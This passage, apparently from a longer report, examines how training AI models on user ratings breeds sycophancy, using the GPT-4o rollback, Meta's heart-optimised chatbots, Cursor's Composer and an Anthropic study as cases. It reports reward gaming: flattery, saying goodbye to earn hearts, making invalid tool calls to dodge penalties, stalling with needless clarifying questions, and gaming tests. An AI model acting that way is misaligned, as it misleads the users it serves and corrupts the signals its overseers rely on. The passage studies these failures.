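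Flattery can influence raters even when they are sceptical of its source. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the replies were the same. Participants who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and rated its quality 0.64 points lower. But the label made no significant difference to how much the reply made them feel they were in the right, or to how willing they were to apologise.

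## What deployed assistants show

Companies collect far more ratings than researchers do, but they seldom learn how an answer affected the person who rated it. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was trained partly on users' ratings. Users who tried it before launch liked it, but four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started to withdraw it because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

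### The GPT-4o update

Much of what outsiders know about the failure comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

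Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing changes to training separately can give little warning of their combined effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers, a flattering answer earns 0.4 less total reward than a candid one, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. The earlier formula for the best policy then implies that training reduces flattery to 0.2% of answers. Now suppose two changes to the training each raise the reward for flattery by 0.3. With either change alone, flattery still earns 0.1 less than candour, and its share is about 4%. With both, it earns 0.2 more than candour, and its share is 45%.

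Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the behaviour of a small number of users trying the new version with that of other users, and those trying it seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the staff's concerns.

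*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and launched one known internally as HH. In A/B tests, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that this team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem.

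The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

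OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without it. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and added that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It described thumbs data as something the company already used to shape its models, while the later account called the signal an addition. Neither account explains how the earlier use differed.

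OpenAI also defended the signal, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible when an answer is broken or off topic. But the person with the savings plan might also give the candid answer a thumbs-down because the news is unwelcome, and that click would look the same.

### Why the A/B test favoured the faulty version

OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, users' choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All three measure how people respond to the assistant's answers, so flattery can improve the results on each. The test of the new version measured the same user approval that its training had rewarded.

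In the savings example, suppose an update replaces the candid answer A with answer C, which is wrong and flattering. The average rating rises from 2 to 5, while quality falls from 2 to 0. An A/B test would correctly measure the three-point rise in ratings. Testing more users would make this estimate more precise but would not reveal the fall in quality.

An A/B test can catch a policy that exploits its reward model's errors, because live users would rate the policy's answers lower than the reward model predicts. The test shows whether training has raised users' approval, but not whether users approve of the right answers.

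The control group shows only the update's total effect on ratings, not how much of that effect came through mood or false beliefs. Measuring that share would again require the reader whom no experiment can produce.

The result does not prove that users enjoyed the flattery, because the update changed several things at once and people may have liked the other changes enough to put up with the praise. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, after all, gave slightly lower ratings to an assistant that was more sycophantic than usual. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

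Public complaints exposed the fault partly because some users already knew what a good answer would look like, as anyone would who had made up a silly business idea. A person who sincerely asks about a savings plan cannot recognise undeserved praise for it, and may be pleased with the answer.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The hindsight experiments suggest that waiting to measure satisfaction helps if users learn in the meantime how the advice turned out. But a developer cannot simply use return visits as the long-term measure, because HH also did well on daily return, and users may come back for flattery as well as for useful advice.

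OpenAI's other promises relied less on approval. The company said it would refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy and add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Concerns about behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI would also give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain its updates more fully. Sycophancy tests or testers' concerns could catch a similar failure because neither depends on whether users were pleased. But OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop training on thumbs data.

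### What hearts rewarded at Meta

The Meta AI experiment with hearts allows a cleaner comparison than the GPT-4o update, because Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise for the most heavily optimised version amounted to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 prompts (95% confidence interval 19 to 37). The moderate version gained about 10 (interval 1 to 19). Helpfulness scores fell by 16% for the most heavily optimised version and 4% for the moderate one. On a set of safety prompts, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% for both.

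The version that most clearly exploited the heart signal also won the A/B test. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and counting words. They measured the loss of helpfulness with a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements.

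They also found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. They thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style, but still suggested using it to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Without those checks, a developer might reject an update because it corrected users more often.

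The three versions were otherwise the same, so the experiment gives good evidence that training on hearts caused the changes in behaviour, but it doesn't give good evidence of why users left more hearts.

Nie and colleagues, who work on AI characters at Meta, openly pursued engagement. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions they deployed increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. A week is too short to show whether the extra use was good for people. To keep its reward model from learning superficial preferences, the team filtered the comparisons given to annotators by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emojis. The team still considered it an open question how best to use users' own signals in reinforcement learning.

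### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked at whether users approve of conversations that could damage their judgement. It defined "disempowerment potential" as the risk that a conversation will lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. For instance, an assistant might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing only one side, or write the message that ends the relationship.

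A language model classified about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to lead users to false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs. Users were rarely passive, and often directly asked the assistant to judge a situation or tell them what to do.

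Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated interactions.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
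| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The middle column supports the concern that users approve of answers that may harm them. The last column shows that users were less approving once they had acted on the advice, but this is limited evidence for hindsight ratings. Researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, such as a user saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me", so low ratings are to be expected.

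Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases to have acted on it, still gave high ratings. They had no reason to rate the assistant lower for confirming the belief unless they learned it was false.

The ratings don't show that disempowering answers caused the approval. Sharma and colleagues didn't know how the same users would have rated more careful answers, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. People who seek validation may give more thumbs-up whatever they read. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so differences between subjects such as relationships and coding don't explain it, but users may also differ within a subject. The sample is also unrepresentative because people choose whether to rate.

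The study also tested whether a reward model would score disempowering answers more highly, as users appeared to. The model was a standard one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers chose 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection changed the share of disempowering answers little, so on these prompts the reward model neither discouraged such answers nor favoured them as strongly as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might suggest. The language model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the comparison is rough.

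### Accepted suggestions and surviving edits

Companies that make coding tools can observe what users do with an answer as well as whether they like it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

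0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns more by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

After training, Cursor's model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate rose almost entirely because the model made fewer suggestions that programmers would reject. Cursor wanted this result because bad suggestions are distracting.

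Cursor also trains Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer gamed this reward in two ways. The company had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, which are faulty requests to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed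 the reward. The simulated booking assistant avoided bad ratings in a similar way when it talked users out of booking.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users trying to get work done are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt at gaming serves as a bug report. This is more convincing for code than for personal advice, because a programmer can run the code, and an edit that stays in place has survived at least some later use. People can still keep code with errors they have not found, and the evaluators who approved faulty programs after a few simple tests made this kind of mistake. Cursor could also detect both tricks by counting tool calls and edits, whereas a user misled by flattery may leave no sign of trouble in the data.

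Developers can keep a model from influencing raters by using automatic tests as the reward, but models can game these too. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on artificial programming tasks with such tests, and the model still sometimes gamed them in unexpected ways.

### Developer practice in late 2026

None of these developers describes a training objective that separates a rating from the answer's influence on the rater. They limit that influence by combining several reward signals, giving paid annotators a larger role, filtering comparisons, and testing models before launch. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a more detailed reward than Meta's single heart, based on predictions of several user behaviours over different periods. A developer can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise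 it. For example, a developer could reward hearts but penalise conversations that end too soon. However, the answers can influence these behaviours too, because they come from people who have read the answers.

Developers report some of their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance and of conversations about mental health, with a language model as the grader. The seven main safety points at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover topics such as cyberattacks, jailbreaks and monitoring, and none mentions sycophancy by name. The card does report that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Its section on data and training describes reinforcement learning for reasoning but does not list the reward signals, so readers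 cannot tell from it whether they still include thumbs-up clicks.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is useful because a developer could reduce sycophancy simply by making an assistant disagree more, for instance by penalising agreement too heavily. Anthropic also says sycophancy has declined across its model generations.

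These tests grade what an assistant writes, not its effect on users. They can also miss behaviour that appears only with certain users, such as the simulated assistant's targeting of vulnerable people. A better score is evidence that a model flatters less in the situations tested, but it doesn't identify the cause and is only weak evidence about whether the model's training still rewards influence.

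Sycophancy can also come from sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, through the stages of training. On a test of social sycophancy, the models were least sycophantic before any training as assistants. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and not from training on preferences. But on a test of another kind of sycophancy, giving up correct answers under pressure, the original models did badly and the fine-tuned models did better. A developer who stopped training on ratings might therefore still have a sycophantic assistant, especially if the example answers were flattering.

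Outsiders can judge current practice only from what companies publish. OpenAI did not disclose the weight of its thumbs signal or the size of the A/B gain, Meta withheld the underlying figures for the ten chatbot versions it used to check its heart predictor, and Cursor did not give the sizes of its tests. OpenAI published its detailed account after users had made the failure obvious. A version that misled people more subtly might have drawn fewer complaints, and OpenAI might never have had to explain it.

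User approval also affects which models a company releases, whether or not it is part of the training reward. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less than GPT-4o had, and some users found it cold. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.
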